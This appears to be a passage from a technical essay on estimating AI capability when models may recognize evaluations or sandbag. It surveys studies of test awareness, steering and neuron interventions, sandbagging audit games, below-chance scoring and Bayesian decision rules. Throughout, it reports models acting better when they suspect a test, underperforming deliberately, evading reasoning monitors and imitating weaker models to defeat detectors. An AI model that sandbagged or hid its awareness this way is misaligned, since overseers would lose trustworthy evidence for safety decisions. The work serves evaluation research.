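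| | Passes with voiced suspicion | Passes without |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy exercises | 117 of 180 (65%) | 120 of 160 (75%) |
| Messy, realistic tasks | 3 of 20 (15%) | 160 of 640 (25%) |
| All tasks | 120 of 200 (60%) | 280 of 800 (35%) |

Suspicion lowers the model's success rate by ten points on both kinds of task. It appears to help overall only because the model voices suspicion mostly on the tidy exercises, which it usually passes. Without suspicion, the model would have passed 420 of the 1,000 runs, so θ is 0.42.

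A model might also start to suspect a test because it got stuck or because the solution seemed too convenient. The difficulty of the task would then have caused the suspicion, so comparing the two groups would again give the wrong estimate of the effect.

Evaluators can avoid these problems by randomizing, for example by running every task with and without a cue that suggests a test and comparing the results. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) used this kind of design in *Propensity Inference*, a study at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something its users wouldn't want, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting it down. They varied 12 features of each workplace independently, collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models and used logistic regression to estimate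 the effect of each feature.

Six of the 12 features were strategic, such as a threat to replace the model, and six were non-strategic, such as the date. The two groups explained the models' behavior about equally well. The features did not include whether the situation was a test, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of evaluation awareness. Evaluators could add a cue about this as a thirteenth feature, but they would then measure the effect of the cue. That may differ from the effect of awareness, because a model might not believe the cue or might have recognized the test without it.

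Järviniemi and colleagues also warn against changing a test until it produces the wanted behaviour and then treating the final version as typical. Evaluators could make this mistake if they kept rewriting a test until the model stopped voicing suspicion. The model might then take the final version for real use, or it might still be suspicious but happen not to say so.

### Voiced suspicion as a measure of awareness

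Nobody can check directly whether a model recognized a test, the way experts can check a grader by marking the same solutions again. Evaluators mostly rely on what the model writes, so they miss any awareness it doesn't mention and can mistake passing remarks for awareness.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for sabotage of AI safety research. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason before answering and in 12.7% when it couldn't. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 36.3% and 26.5%. GPT-5 never mentioned the possibility, but AISI couldn't see its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it was unaware. Models that mentioned a test often went on to reason confidently as though the situation was real.

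Chance also affects whether a model voices suspicion. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri proposes measuring awareness from the scores the model uses to choose each next word, instead of waiting for it to write that it suspects a test. In his experiments, the chance of at least one voiced suspicion in 100 attempts was about 97%. If the attempts were independent, a rate of only 3.5% per attempt would produce that figure. At that rate, an evaluator who ran the prompt once would usually see no suspicion, even though the model might well have recognized the test.

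Researchers can also look for awareness in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Heidari and colleagues did this for six open-weight models by comparing activations for prompts that mentioned a real user with those for prompts that mentioned an AI evaluator. They used the average difference as a *probe*, scoring each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. At its best layer, the probe distinguished test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model.

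The probe's scores had almost no relation to what the models wrote. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models the strongest correlation was no better than with a random direction. This might mean that models often recognize a test without saying so. But it could also mean that the probe is poor at detecting awareness, particularly since Nayan and colleagues found that format can be mistaken for awareness. At least 93.9% of each model's responses also voiced no suspicion, which left little to compare the probe's scores with.

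How often a model says it suspects a test may become less informative as models improve. According to thezvi, OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra found more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra, and found that the newer model was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. So if a future model rarely says it suspects a test, that may not show that it rarely recognizes one.

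### Adding and removing the suspicious sentences

Some researchers have edited a model's written reasoning to see whether saying it may be in a test changes what it does next. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly, such as by secretly breaking a rule. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that adding or removing test-aware reasoning changed how often the models in that study acted covertly. This is better evidence that such reasoning affects behaviour than a correlation between suspicion and good behaviour, because the researchers chose when the reasoning appeared.

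Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that the training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%, while voiced awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Awareness might therefore explain part of the improvement. If both rates come from comparable runs, we can bound this effect in the same way as θ. If the trained model would have acted covertly outside a test in every run where it voiced awareness, its rate of covert actions would be at most 4.9%, still far below 13%. For awareness to explain the whole improvement, the model would have to be aware without saying so in about another 8% of runs. All of these results concern the models' conduct.

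Knecht and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on open-weight reasoning models and found that adding or removing voiced awareness had at most a small effect on the models' answers. The two results may differ because the models differ or because awareness affects covert actions more than ordinary answers. Knecht and colleagues' result is good evidence that voicing awareness has little influence in those models. It doesn't show the same for recognizing the test, because a model may still recognize it from clues in the prompt after the sentence about it is deleted.

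A smaller project shows how easily such effects can appear by chance. *The prompt is the tell not the reasoning trace* describes an experiment with 16,000 runs and eight models, some of which were explicitly told they were in an evaluation. The author first attributed a 22-point change in one model's behaviour to the model saying it was being evaluated, but the effect disappeared in a new sample with the analysis fixed in advance.

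### Making the test more realistic

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three kinds of remedy: making tests more like real use, limiting what models learn about tests in training, and suppressing awareness directly. Evaluators can treat each as an experiment by checking whether it changes the model's results.

Souly and colleagues at AISI tried to make their sabotage tests more realistic. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model takes the test while another plays the users and invents the software's output. The results often looked fake, so the team studied how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, works and built a closer imitation. They also ran real tasks from AISI staff's use of Claude Code through the imitation.

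When shown a real transcript and a simulated one side by side, most models did worse than chance at identifying the simulation. The best model, the early version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 judged the new simulation less test-like than the original Petri in 74% of comparisons. This is strong evidence that the simulated environment no longer contained many clues these models could detect, though a more capable model may notice details they missed. The inference also depends on the assumption that a model which can't identify a test when asked won't recognize one while it works.

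But the models could still recognize the sabotage tests, mostly because of the tasks. The scenarios were more sensitive than anything in AISI's ordinary work, and the models often mentioned this. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found, in open-weight models, that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. It also found that removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models, so the instructions in some tests may cause part of the awareness those tests measure.

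AISI found no confirmed sabotage. If the runs in which a model mentioned a test are uninformative, its sabotage rate outside tests could still be up to about 17% for the early Opus 4.5 and 36% for Sonnet 4.5, even assuming the models never suspected a test without saying so. These upper limits are probably too high, because the models often mentioned a test in passing without treating the situation as one. The simulation could also rewind a conversation and try again after the model became suspicious, so AISI reported results separately for the final attempt and for all attempts.

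Souly and colleagues point out that suspicion caused by the task may not matter if the same tasks occur in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there. This holds for predicting conduct in real use, but not for inferring θ. If suspicion makes the model fail a task it could solve, that failure is suppression even if it also happens in real use.

In a capability test, evaluators could give the model the same tasks in both an artificial and a realistic setting. If the pass rate rose from 40% to 46% in the realistic setting, θ would be at least 0.46, provided there were no false passes. A fall would be ambiguous because realistic settings are often messier and harder. If the rate didn't change, awareness might have no effect, or the model might have recognized both versions as tests.

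### Comparing tests with real use

In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) explains why a better test alone may not be enough. A model that can find any clue distinguishing tests from real use could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Its test results would then match those of a model that always behaves well. Evaluators can tell the two apart only with evidence other than test behaviour, such as records of real use.

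OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen made such a comparison in November 2026. They tested whether six models respect warnings, then looked for similar situations in anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. They found that all six models did worse in the test than in the Codex records, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although evaluators usually fear that models will do better in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports the study's results, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's wider approach.

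The models said they suspected a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their success seemed to depend more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed it. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its input, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time. That belief gives a model a reason to ignore a real warning, because it may mistake the warning for an attacker's trick.

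The comparison measures the gap between the test and the real cases even if the models never voice awareness. To attribute the gap to awareness, we also have to assume that the cases are equally difficult, but Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that the matching is approximate. The difference between 61.3% and 22.8% has the same weakness as the difference between 60% and 35% in the running example, because models may guess the purpose correctly more often on easier cases.

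Comparing a capability test with real use is harder still. Real tasks rarely come with a correct answer, users tend to choose tasks they expect the model to manage, and they often help when it gets stuck. The comparison is especially difficult for dangerous capabilities because developers try to block the requests that would reveal them. Developers can get around some of these problems by replaying real conversations in a simulation, but OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that inconsistent responses from the simulated tools can show the model that it is being tested.

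Evaluators without records of real use can at least compare questions that look more and less like tests. Kaplan (2026) did this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* while measuring how harmful training changes a model's conduct. The most test-like questions showed as much change as the others. This is mildly reassuring, but all the questions were recognizable as tests, so the comparison couldn't rule out an effect of evaluation awareness that was the same for all of them.

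### Suppressing awareness inside the model

If a model always recognizes a test, evaluators with access to its internals can try to switch off the recognition. The usual method, *steering*, adds or subtracts a direction in the model's activations. Heidari and colleagues used such a direction as a probe. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model voiced awareness of being tested less often, and misaligned behaviour rose. Longterm Wiki reports that suppressing one direction, labelled "Testing vs. Conversation", cut voiced awareness from about 80% to between 0% and 40% and raised misaligned behaviour from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

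The natural interpretation is that the model had been behaving well because it recognized the test. However, the steering might have weakened its good behaviour directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tested this by altering individual neurons in QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, and in versions of another called OLMo 3. Their procedure was:

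1. Collect reasoning in which the model voices awareness.
2. Find the neurons whose activity differs most between the sentences that voice awareness and the rest of the reasoning.
3. Run the model again with those neurons fixed at their average level from the rest of the reasoning.
4. Do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, as a control.

Altering 5,000 of these neurons cut the rate of voiced awareness to at most 1.4%. Before the change, it ranged from 12.6% to 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark. Altering random neurons had little effect. Altering the 5,000 also made QwQ-32B refuse fewer harmful requests, even in runs where it would not have voiced awareness anyway. The loss of sentences voicing awareness explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, which fits Knecht and colleagues' finding that voicing awareness has little effect.

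Feng and colleagues then repeated the experiment while preserving the part of the neurons' output that directly promotes refusal. Voiced awareness stayed low, but about half of the lost refusals came back. So roughly half of the fall in refusals was unrelated to whether the model thought it was being tested. An evaluator who attributed the whole fall to awareness would have greatly overestimated awareness's effect.

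It is less clear how much silent awareness the method removed. When Feng and colleagues altered 30,000 of the selected neurons, a probe's reading of silent awareness before the model began reasoning fell by 1.98. Altering random neurons lowered it by 1.07, so more than half of the measured fall could be a general effect of altering neurons. Feng and colleagues note that the result depends on the probe being a good measure of silent awareness.

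Other experiments suggest that one kind of suppression won't work for every model. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering awareness affected models' behaviour differently. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that reducing awareness overall is a poor goal because a model can think about a test in several ways, which affect its behaviour differently. The OpenAI study supports this, since models that guessed different purposes for the test had very different results.

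Santos-Grueiro instead tried removing the clues during training, by penalizing a model when a probe could detect from its activations whether it was in a test-like situation. In three artificial examples of bad behaviour that depended on the situation, the training reduced that behaviour without a measurable loss of usefulness. But in one of them, a model that wrote insecure code after a trigger, the behaviour faded even though the probe could still detect the trigger. The method can make it harder for a model to behave differently in tests, but it can't guarantee that every usable clue is gone.

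None of these experiments measures how much awareness lowers a capability score. The closest evidence is that altering the neurons didn't change accuracy on Feng and colleagues' tests of general ability. This suggests that their method does little damage, though it might do more on other tasks. Some of the selected neurons promote words such as "test" and "testing", so altering them might hurt performance on programming, which often involves writing tests. Stronger interventions can also do more damage, as when Heidari and colleagues steered one model so hard that it sometimes returned nothing.

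Evaluators could adapt this design to the running example by giving the model the same tasks in three conditions: unaltered, with the awareness neurons suppressed, and with the same number of random neurons altered. Suppose the pass rates were 40%, 48% and 39%. That would be good evidence that awareness had been lowering the pass rate, and θ would be at least 0.48 if there were no false passes. If the rates were 40%, 33% and 39%, suppressing the neurons might have damaged a skill the tasks required, or it might have stopped the model from recognizing a benchmark and recalling its answers. Even rates of 40%, 40% and 39% wouldn't prove that awareness was harmless, because damage to the model could have cancelled out a gain from suppressing awareness.

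## What a low score shows when a model may be holding back

A model that recognizes a test may sandbag, and a deliberate failure can look exactly like a genuine one. If a model solves a hard problem without cheating or leaked answers, that success sets a floor on its capability. A failure shows only that the model didn't solve the problem on that attempt, with that prompt and scaffold. Evaluators can treat a failure as a ceiling only if they assume that the model tried and that a better set-up wouldn't have helped.

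In the running example, the floor is 0.40 if there were no false passes, and any ceiling below 1 comes from the limit the evaluators assume on suppression.

### Why the limit is one-sided

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, derives a version of this asymmetry from the single axiom that a system's reply depends only on what it perceives of its input. A system must therefore give the same reply to any two inputs that look the same to it. Mahran groups together the inputs that a system can't tell apart and calls this grouping the system's *partition*. One system is at least as sharp as another if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the other can.

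A sharper system can ignore some of the differences it perceives and reply exactly as a less sharp one would, but a less sharp system can't respond to differences it doesn't perceive. If two questions look identical to a system but have no correct answer in common, it will get at least one wrong. So a model that passes everything may be far sharper than the evaluator, but it can't be less sharp on the inputs tested.

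Mahran illustrates this with a judge who reads only the final answer of each worked solution to a problem. A solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible solutions. In the test, the judge sends a model a solution, and the model passes if it returns one with the same final answer.

| What the model perceives | Result |
|---|---|
| The reasoning and the answer | Can pass all 20 |
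| The answer only | Can pass all 20 |
| The answer only, but it misreads 8 as 3 | Fails some 3s or 8s |
| The reasoning and the answer, but it misreads 8 as 3 | Fails some 3s or 8s |

The judge can't distinguish the first two models, although only one of them can read the reasoning. If the first model is hiding that ability, a detector that flags every model that fails the test would miss it and flag the two models that honestly misread.

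Adding a second judge who reads only the reasoning lets a cooperative model show that it reads both parts. A model that is hiding this ability can still send back valid solutions whatever it receives, so it fails on the ten flawed ones just like a model that can't read the reasoning. The second judge can therefore raise the minimum capability that evaluators can infer, but it doesn't help them tell whether a model that fails is hiding the ability.

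Mahran proves this in general. If a model can tell apart everything that a weaker model can, it has some way of replying that exactly reproduces the weaker model's behaviour, and no evaluator who sees only behaviour could then distinguish the two. Models A and B in the running example had the same pass rate but might have differed in their individual answers. These two models would give the same answer to every question, so better questions wouldn't help. Mahran concludes that a safety case can't show from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability, unless it assumes the model is cooperating.

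The theory concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which a task may require but which isn't enough to complete it. A program that copies its input passes the judge's test every time without understanding anything. Mahran's theorem therefore gives a weaker floor than solving a hard problem does. The conclusion about ceilings still applies to capability, because a model that imitates a weaker model also reproduces the weaker model's failures.

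### Real models and the idealized one

The theorem shows that there is a way of replying that would let a stronger model imitate a weaker one exactly, but it doesn't show that a real model could work it out. Exact imitation is demanding because the stronger model would have to predict the weaker one's mistakes on every question. If it made a recognizable slip in 1% of its runs, an evaluation with 400 runs would have a 98% chance of containing at least one.

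However, evaluators have to recognize the slip. Mahran points out that any pattern of replies could come from some honest model with unusual weaknesses, so an odd mistake is evidence of concealment only if evaluators know what honest mistakes look like. Imperfect concealment can also go unnoticed if evaluators run few tests or grade them coarsely.

The axiom also rules out memory, because it requires the same input to always get the same reply. Real AI agents may keep notes, and a model may see earlier tasks in the same conversation. The argument about concealment doesn't lose much, since a model with memory can behave as if it had none, but the floor is weaker because a model that can't tell two questions apart might give different replies at different times and get both right by luck. Mahran calculates that a model replying at random to such a pair has at most a 1/4 chance of passing both.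 If the evaluators ask each question five times, the chance of passing every time falls below 0.1%.

Finally, a less sharp model is guaranteed to fail only if the evaluators test a pair of inputs it confuses. Mahran assumes they test everything, which is impossible in practice.

### Certifying a capability from a finite number of tests

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) studies how much evaluators can infer about tasks they didn't test. It defines a capability as a summary of a model's results over a whole family of tasks, such as its average or worst score.

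For an average over one known mix of tasks, random sampling works however the model is built. If a developer wants a separate average for each of m settings, such as different languages or groups of users, the number of runs needed is at most proportional to

(1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε².

Here ε is the largest acceptable error, δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and V measures how badly a single pool of test tasks represents all the settings. V is 0 when the settings are identical and m − 1 when m settings have no tasks in common, so ten settings with no shared tasks need at least ten times as many runs as one. When settings share some tasks, evaluators can save runs by sampling from a shared pool and giving each result more weight in settings where that task is more common.

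Worst-case claims are much harder to certify, because a model's errors could all be on a few tasks that nobody tested. Wu and colleagues show that, for one broad class of models, telling a perfect model from one with M errors can take about 2^n/M tests, where 2^n is the number of possible inputs. With about a billion inputs and 1,000 errors, that is roughly a million tests.

Similarly, evaluators can easily miss a rare success. Suppose a model can do one in 1,000 of a family of dangerous tasks and always tries its best. If the evaluators test the model on 400 of these tasks, chosen at random, they have a 67% chance of seeing no success.

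The two theories address different gaps in the evidence. Wu and colleagues define capability by the results the grader records, so a model that withheld its ability on every task would count as having low capability. Their method could show that the model in the running example passes about 40% of the whole task family under the test conditions. It couldn't show that θ is below 0.50, because more tests of this kind estimate q, not θ.

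### Five models and a blinded team

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well evaluators can detect hidden ability. One team prepared five language models, two of which performed below their ability on certain tests. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify those two, without knowing how many there were or how the first team had made them. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts, probe activations and compare each model with a weak reference model they knew to be honest. They then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could also train the models.

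| Model | Truth | Stated chance of sandbagging, before training | Stated chance, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged broadly | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on computer security tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities, because the rules rewarded figures of at least 90% for sandbagging models and at most 50% for honest ones. Still, the team wrote after the first phase that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

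Cedar imitated the answers of the weak reference model, and Yew was a copy of that model with extra layers that did nothing. The two therefore behaved almost alike, but the team reached opposite verdicts on them, and both verdicts were wrong. Mahran recommends that any test of a sandbagging detector include as a control an honestly weak model that performs at the level the concealing model appears to have. Yew was close to such a control. A study without one could have missed how often the team suspected honest models.

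Behavioural tests misled the team most. An automated transcript reader flagged the model Baobab as suspicious, partly because its 49.9% score on science questions was so close to 50%. The team also tried many prompts, expecting a sandbagging model to improve more than an honest one. But Cedar, which was sandbagging, improved less than some honest models, and even irrelevant prompts, such as Bible verses, sometimes raised honest models' scores. An eight-point gain on security tasks correctly suggested that Oak was sandbagging, but many other alarms were false.

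Probes trained to detect dishonesty did better. They gave higher readings for Cedar across many tests, but they also responded to harmless habits in other models, such as overusing double negatives. The probes for Oak didn't work. The team couldn't tell which readings to trust, so it mostly ignored them and missed its best evidence against Cedar.

Training was the most useful method. The team trained a model on one correct worked answer from a test, then measured how much its score on that test rose. Cedar's large gains revealed that it had been holding back. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's security tasks, but Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score there by 35 percentage points.

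Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, so the team kept suspecting it, and the reference model gained ten points on a reasoning test. A rise in score could therefore mean either that the model had been sandbagging or that the original prompt was poor.

### Extra training as evidence of capability

The false alarms matter if evaluators want to know whether a model is sandbagging, but they matter less for the developer's promise, which is about what the model can do when fully elicited. A poor prompt and deliberate underperformance both lower the score below θ, and training can correct for either.

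Suppose the evaluators train the model in the running example on one correct demonstration, and its pass rate on other tasks rises from 40% to 54%. If there are no false passes, θ is at least 0.54 and the developer must provide the safeguards, whether or not the model had been holding back.

The evaluators have to check that the training didn't give away the answers. In the auditing game, one test was noughts and crosses against an opponent that always played the same way. Most models scored close to 100% after training because they could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration. Oak's 35-point gain was much larger than the 13 points it had been withholding, so some of the gain came from better elicitation or new learning. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score, which would make a gain look slightly too large unless they confirmed it on new questions.

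If the score stays at 40% after training, evaluators can infer a ceiling only by assuming that the training would have removed any sandbagging. The auditing game supports this assumption when the demonstration comes from the same kind of task. Results were mixed when it came from a different kind. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on security tasks by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks revealed nothing about the one kind it sandbagged on. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model might perform well when it detects training and keep holding back elsewhere. For open-ended work such as research, evaluators may not have a correct demonstration to train the model on.

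Evaluators can also add random noise to a model's internal workings and see whether its score rises. Mahran describes experiments by Tice and colleagues in which this sometimes improved the scores of sandbagging models. That result is consistent with the theorem about imitation, because adding noise produces a different model. Taylor and colleagues found the method unreliable on Cedar and Oak. The best score with noise averaged 9% above the original on tasks where the models sandbagged, but also 4% above it on tasks where they didn't.

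Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, had more success by disabling a small share of *attention heads*, the components that move information between words. In four models following instructions to underperform, this recovered more of the lost accuracy than disabling random heads did, and it lowered accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 points. But Niyigaba and colleagues chose the heads by comparing each model's activity under honest and sandbagging instructions. Evaluators of an unfamiliar model don't have a condition in which they know it is being honest.

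### Scores below chance

Some evaluators look for a pattern of answers that only a knowledgeable model would produce. Clinical psychologists use this idea to identify people who fake memory problems. Someone who knows nothing should get about half of two-option questions right by guessing, so someone who does much worse probably knows some of the answers and is avoiding them.

Suppose a model gets 160 of 400 two-option questions right. Guessing would get about 200 right, with a standard deviation of 10, and would produce a score of 160 or lower about once in 25,000 tests. If the model deliberately missed every question it knew and guessed on the rest, it knew the answers to about 20% of the questions, because guessing on the other 80% would get half of them right, for a score of 40%.

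*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the method on three small open models, using 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. When told to underperform, none of the models scored below the chance rate of 10% in any subject. The lowest score was 15.6%.

The instruction to do badly had little effect on two of the models, Qwen and Phi. The third, Llama, followed it mainly by favouring the fifth and sixth options, whatever the question. On physics questions where the fifth option was correct, the instruction raised Llama's accuracy by 33 points, which suggests that it wasn't avoiding the right answers. Evaluators could look for a change in which options a model favours, but they would need honest answers for comparison.

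Qwen and Phi scored below chance when told to pick the answer they thought least likely. Qwen got only 2.4% of the economics questions right this way, but it got just 54.6% right under honest instructions, so the low score doesn't mean it knew nearly all the answers. With ten options, a model can avoid the right answer by finding one that is clearly wrong, which is much easier than finding the right one. A low score therefore shows hidden knowledge more clearly with two options than with ten.

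These are small models following a simple instruction, and Cacioli doesn't rule out better results with more capable ones. But scores below chance are rare even among people who fake poor performance. A score at or above chance is weak evidence of honesty, particularly because a model imitating a weaker one would normally also score above chance.

### A test based on the reasons for holding back

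*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) works out what an agent's scores should look like from its reasons for sandbagging. In the paper's model, an agent faces 50 tasks and chooses one of five actions on each. Each task is scored from 0 to 90, with higher scores meaning more danger. The agent wants high scores, but the evaluators shut it down if its total reaches a threshold. If it stays below the threshold, it can then act freely for a further period.

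The best strategy is often to take dangerous actions at first and switch to safer ones as the total approaches the threshold. An incompetent agent, by contrast, takes the least dangerous action throughout. The statistical test calculates

probability of the scores if incompetent / probability of the scores if sandbagging.

The test assumes that the agent is sandbagging and rejects this only if the ratio is high enough. Suppose the sandbagging agent would choose the most dangerous action on the first task. That action scores 0 with probability 0.01 and 90 with probability 0.75. The incompetent agent scores 0 with probability 0.95 and 90 with probability 0.01. A first score of 0 therefore multiplies the ratio by 95, and a first score of 90 divides it by 75. Once the sandbagging agent switches to the least dangerous action, both agents have the same score probabilities, so further scores don't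 change the ratio.

In simulations with a lenient threshold of 500 points, the test distinguished the two kinds of agent almost perfectly. With a threshold of 100, which allows only one extremely dangerous response, it was almost useless even when the free period lasted just 100 steps. A sandbagging agent has to look harmless nearly all the time under a threshold that strict. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping agents unaware of how strict the threshold is and how much freedom they could have afterwards.

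The test has been useful only in simulation so far, and it needs a precise description of both kinds of agent. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent aware of the test could sandbag in a way that evades it. Failing to reject sandbagging doesn't prove that it occurred, because the scores may fit both explanations.

### How far a negative result should lower suspicion

Suppose evaluators run a detector on a model and it finds no sandbagging. Let π be the probability they gave to sandbagging beforehand, m the detector's miss rate and a its false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability of sandbagging is now

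πm / [πm + (1 − π)(1 − a)].

For example, if 20 of 100 models are sandbagging, a detector with a 30% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would clear 6 of the 20 sandbagging models and 72 of the 80 honest ones. About 8% of the 78 cleared models would be sandbagging. The next table keeps the 20% starting probability and the 10% false-alarm rate.

| Miss rate | Probability of sandbagging after a negative result |
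|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 8% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 20% |
| 100% | 22% |

If the detector misses 90% of sandbagging models, it clears them as often as it clears honest models, so a negative result doesn't change the probability that a model is sandbagging. If it misses all of them, as a behavioural detector would if they imitated honest models exactly, a negative result slightly raises that probability because the detector flags only honest models.

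A negative result from a second detector helps only if that detector can catch models that the first one misses. If both detectors have the same error rates, two negative results lower the probability that the model is holding back to about 3% when their errors are independent, but leave it at 8% when their errors are identical.

The developer also needs to know how much sandbagging might have lowered the score. Suppose sandbagging is the only possible bias and, given the score of 40%, a sandbagging model is equally likely to have any suppression rate from 0 to 0.6. Two thirds of those rates put θ above 0.50. If the first detector misses large and small amounts of sandbagging equally often, its negative result lowers the probability that the safeguards are required from about 13% to 5%.

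The miss rate is hard to measure because nobody has a collection of real sandbagging models to test. Taylor and colleagues had only two sandbagging models in their final game and declined to estimate detection rates. Training on one demonstration exposed the hidden ability of both, but a method that misses 78% of sandbagging models would still catch both about 5% of the time. With that miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, a negative result would lower the probability that a model is sandbagging only from 20% to 18%.

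Miss rates can also vary a lot between kinds of artificial example. In a practice game with simpler models, the blinded team caught one of the two sandbagging models from its answers and raised no false alarms. Noise roughly doubled the scores of models following an instruction to underperform, but affected Cedar and Oak much less. Training models to stop refusing requests had recovered hidden abilities in earlier studies, but it recovered nothing from these two.

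Real sandbagging might be easier to detect than these artificial examples, because the model might have to work out in its written reasoning when and how to underperform. It might also be harder to detect, because a model pursuing its own goals could adapt to the evaluators' methods. If evaluators measure a 30% miss rate on artificial examples but miss 80% of real sandbagging, they will report an 8% probability of sandbagging after a negative result when it should be 18%.

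## Deciding and reporting when only a range is known

If an evaluator reports an 8% chance of sandbagging when it should be 18%, the error matters to the developer only if it changes the decision about the safeguards. Whether it does depends on how bad a wrong decision would be.

### Expected loss

Suppose that restricting the model, by adding the promised safeguards, causes a loss of 1 if the model is really below the threshold, and releasing it unrestricted causes a loss of 10 if it is above. The right decision causes no loss. If P is the probability that θ exceeds 0.50, the expected loss is 1 − P for restriction and 10P for unrestricted release. Restriction has the lower expected loss when 10P > 1 − P, which means P is above 1/11, or about 9%.

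In the sandbagging example, the developer should release the model if the chance of sandbagging is 8%, which gives a P of about 5%, and restrict it if the chance is 18%, which gives a P of 12%. With the same starting probability and false-alarm rate, a negative result from the detector justifies release only if the detector misses fewer than about 57% of sandbagging models.

The prior on suppression can also reverse the decision. The evaluator who expected suppression of about 5% put P at 2%, so her expected loss is 0.2 for release and 0.98 for restriction. The evaluator who expected about 20% put P at 50%, so his expected loss is 5 for release and 0.5 for restriction. They would agree only if a wrong release were over 55 times as bad as a wrong restriction, or if it were less bad than a wrong restriction. An evaluator who expects 10%, with a Beta(2, 18) prior, gets a P of 9.9%. Restriction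 then has only a slightly lower expected loss than release, and a developer could avoid the safeguards by arguing for a slightly lower estimate of suppression.

Higher stakes make the prior less important. If a wrong release were 100 times as bad as a wrong restriction, the cut-off would fall to about 1% and both evaluators would restrict the model. That ratio seems reasonable for weapons, but the developer would then have to restrict nearly every model, because few evaluators could honestly put P below 1%.

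We can use the same arithmetic to value further evidence. More runs of the same test are worth almost nothing because they would barely change P. Suppose the developer could delay the release for a month, at a loss of 0.3, and learn for certain whether θ exceeds 0.50. The delay is worthwhile if P is 50%, because restricting the model immediately has an expected loss of 0.5, but it isn't worthwhile if P is 2%.

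### Minimax regret

A developer who can't defend any prior can use the *minimax regret* rule, which is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the extra loss from a decision compared with the best one in hindsight. If the range for θ includes values on both sides of the 0.50 threshold, restricting the model can cause a regret of at most 1, while releasing it can cause a regret of 10, so the developer restricts it.

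The rule requires limits on the bias, though not probabilities. With s at most 0.3 and f at most 0.1, the range extends above 0.50 for any model that passes more than 35% of its runs, so the developer in effect applies a 35% threshold to the raw score. Lowering the limit on s to 0.2 raises that threshold to 40%, and the model in the example is no longer restricted.

| What the evaluators assume | Result | Rule | Decision |
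|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression of about 5%, no false passes | P = 2% | Expected loss | Release |
| Suppression of about 20%, no false passes | P = 50% | Expected loss | Restrict |
| s at most 0.3, f at most 0.1 | θ from 0.33 to 0.57 | Minimax regret | Restrict |
| The same limits, and at most 10% of all results wrong | θ from 0.33 to 0.50 | Minimax regret | Release |

The main objection is that the rule ignores how likely the bad outcome is. A range of 0.10 to 0.51 leads to the same decision as one of 0.49 to 0.90. If the evaluators can't put an upper bound on suppression, even a model that passes 5% of its runs has a range that extends to 1, so the developer could have decided to restrict it without running the test.

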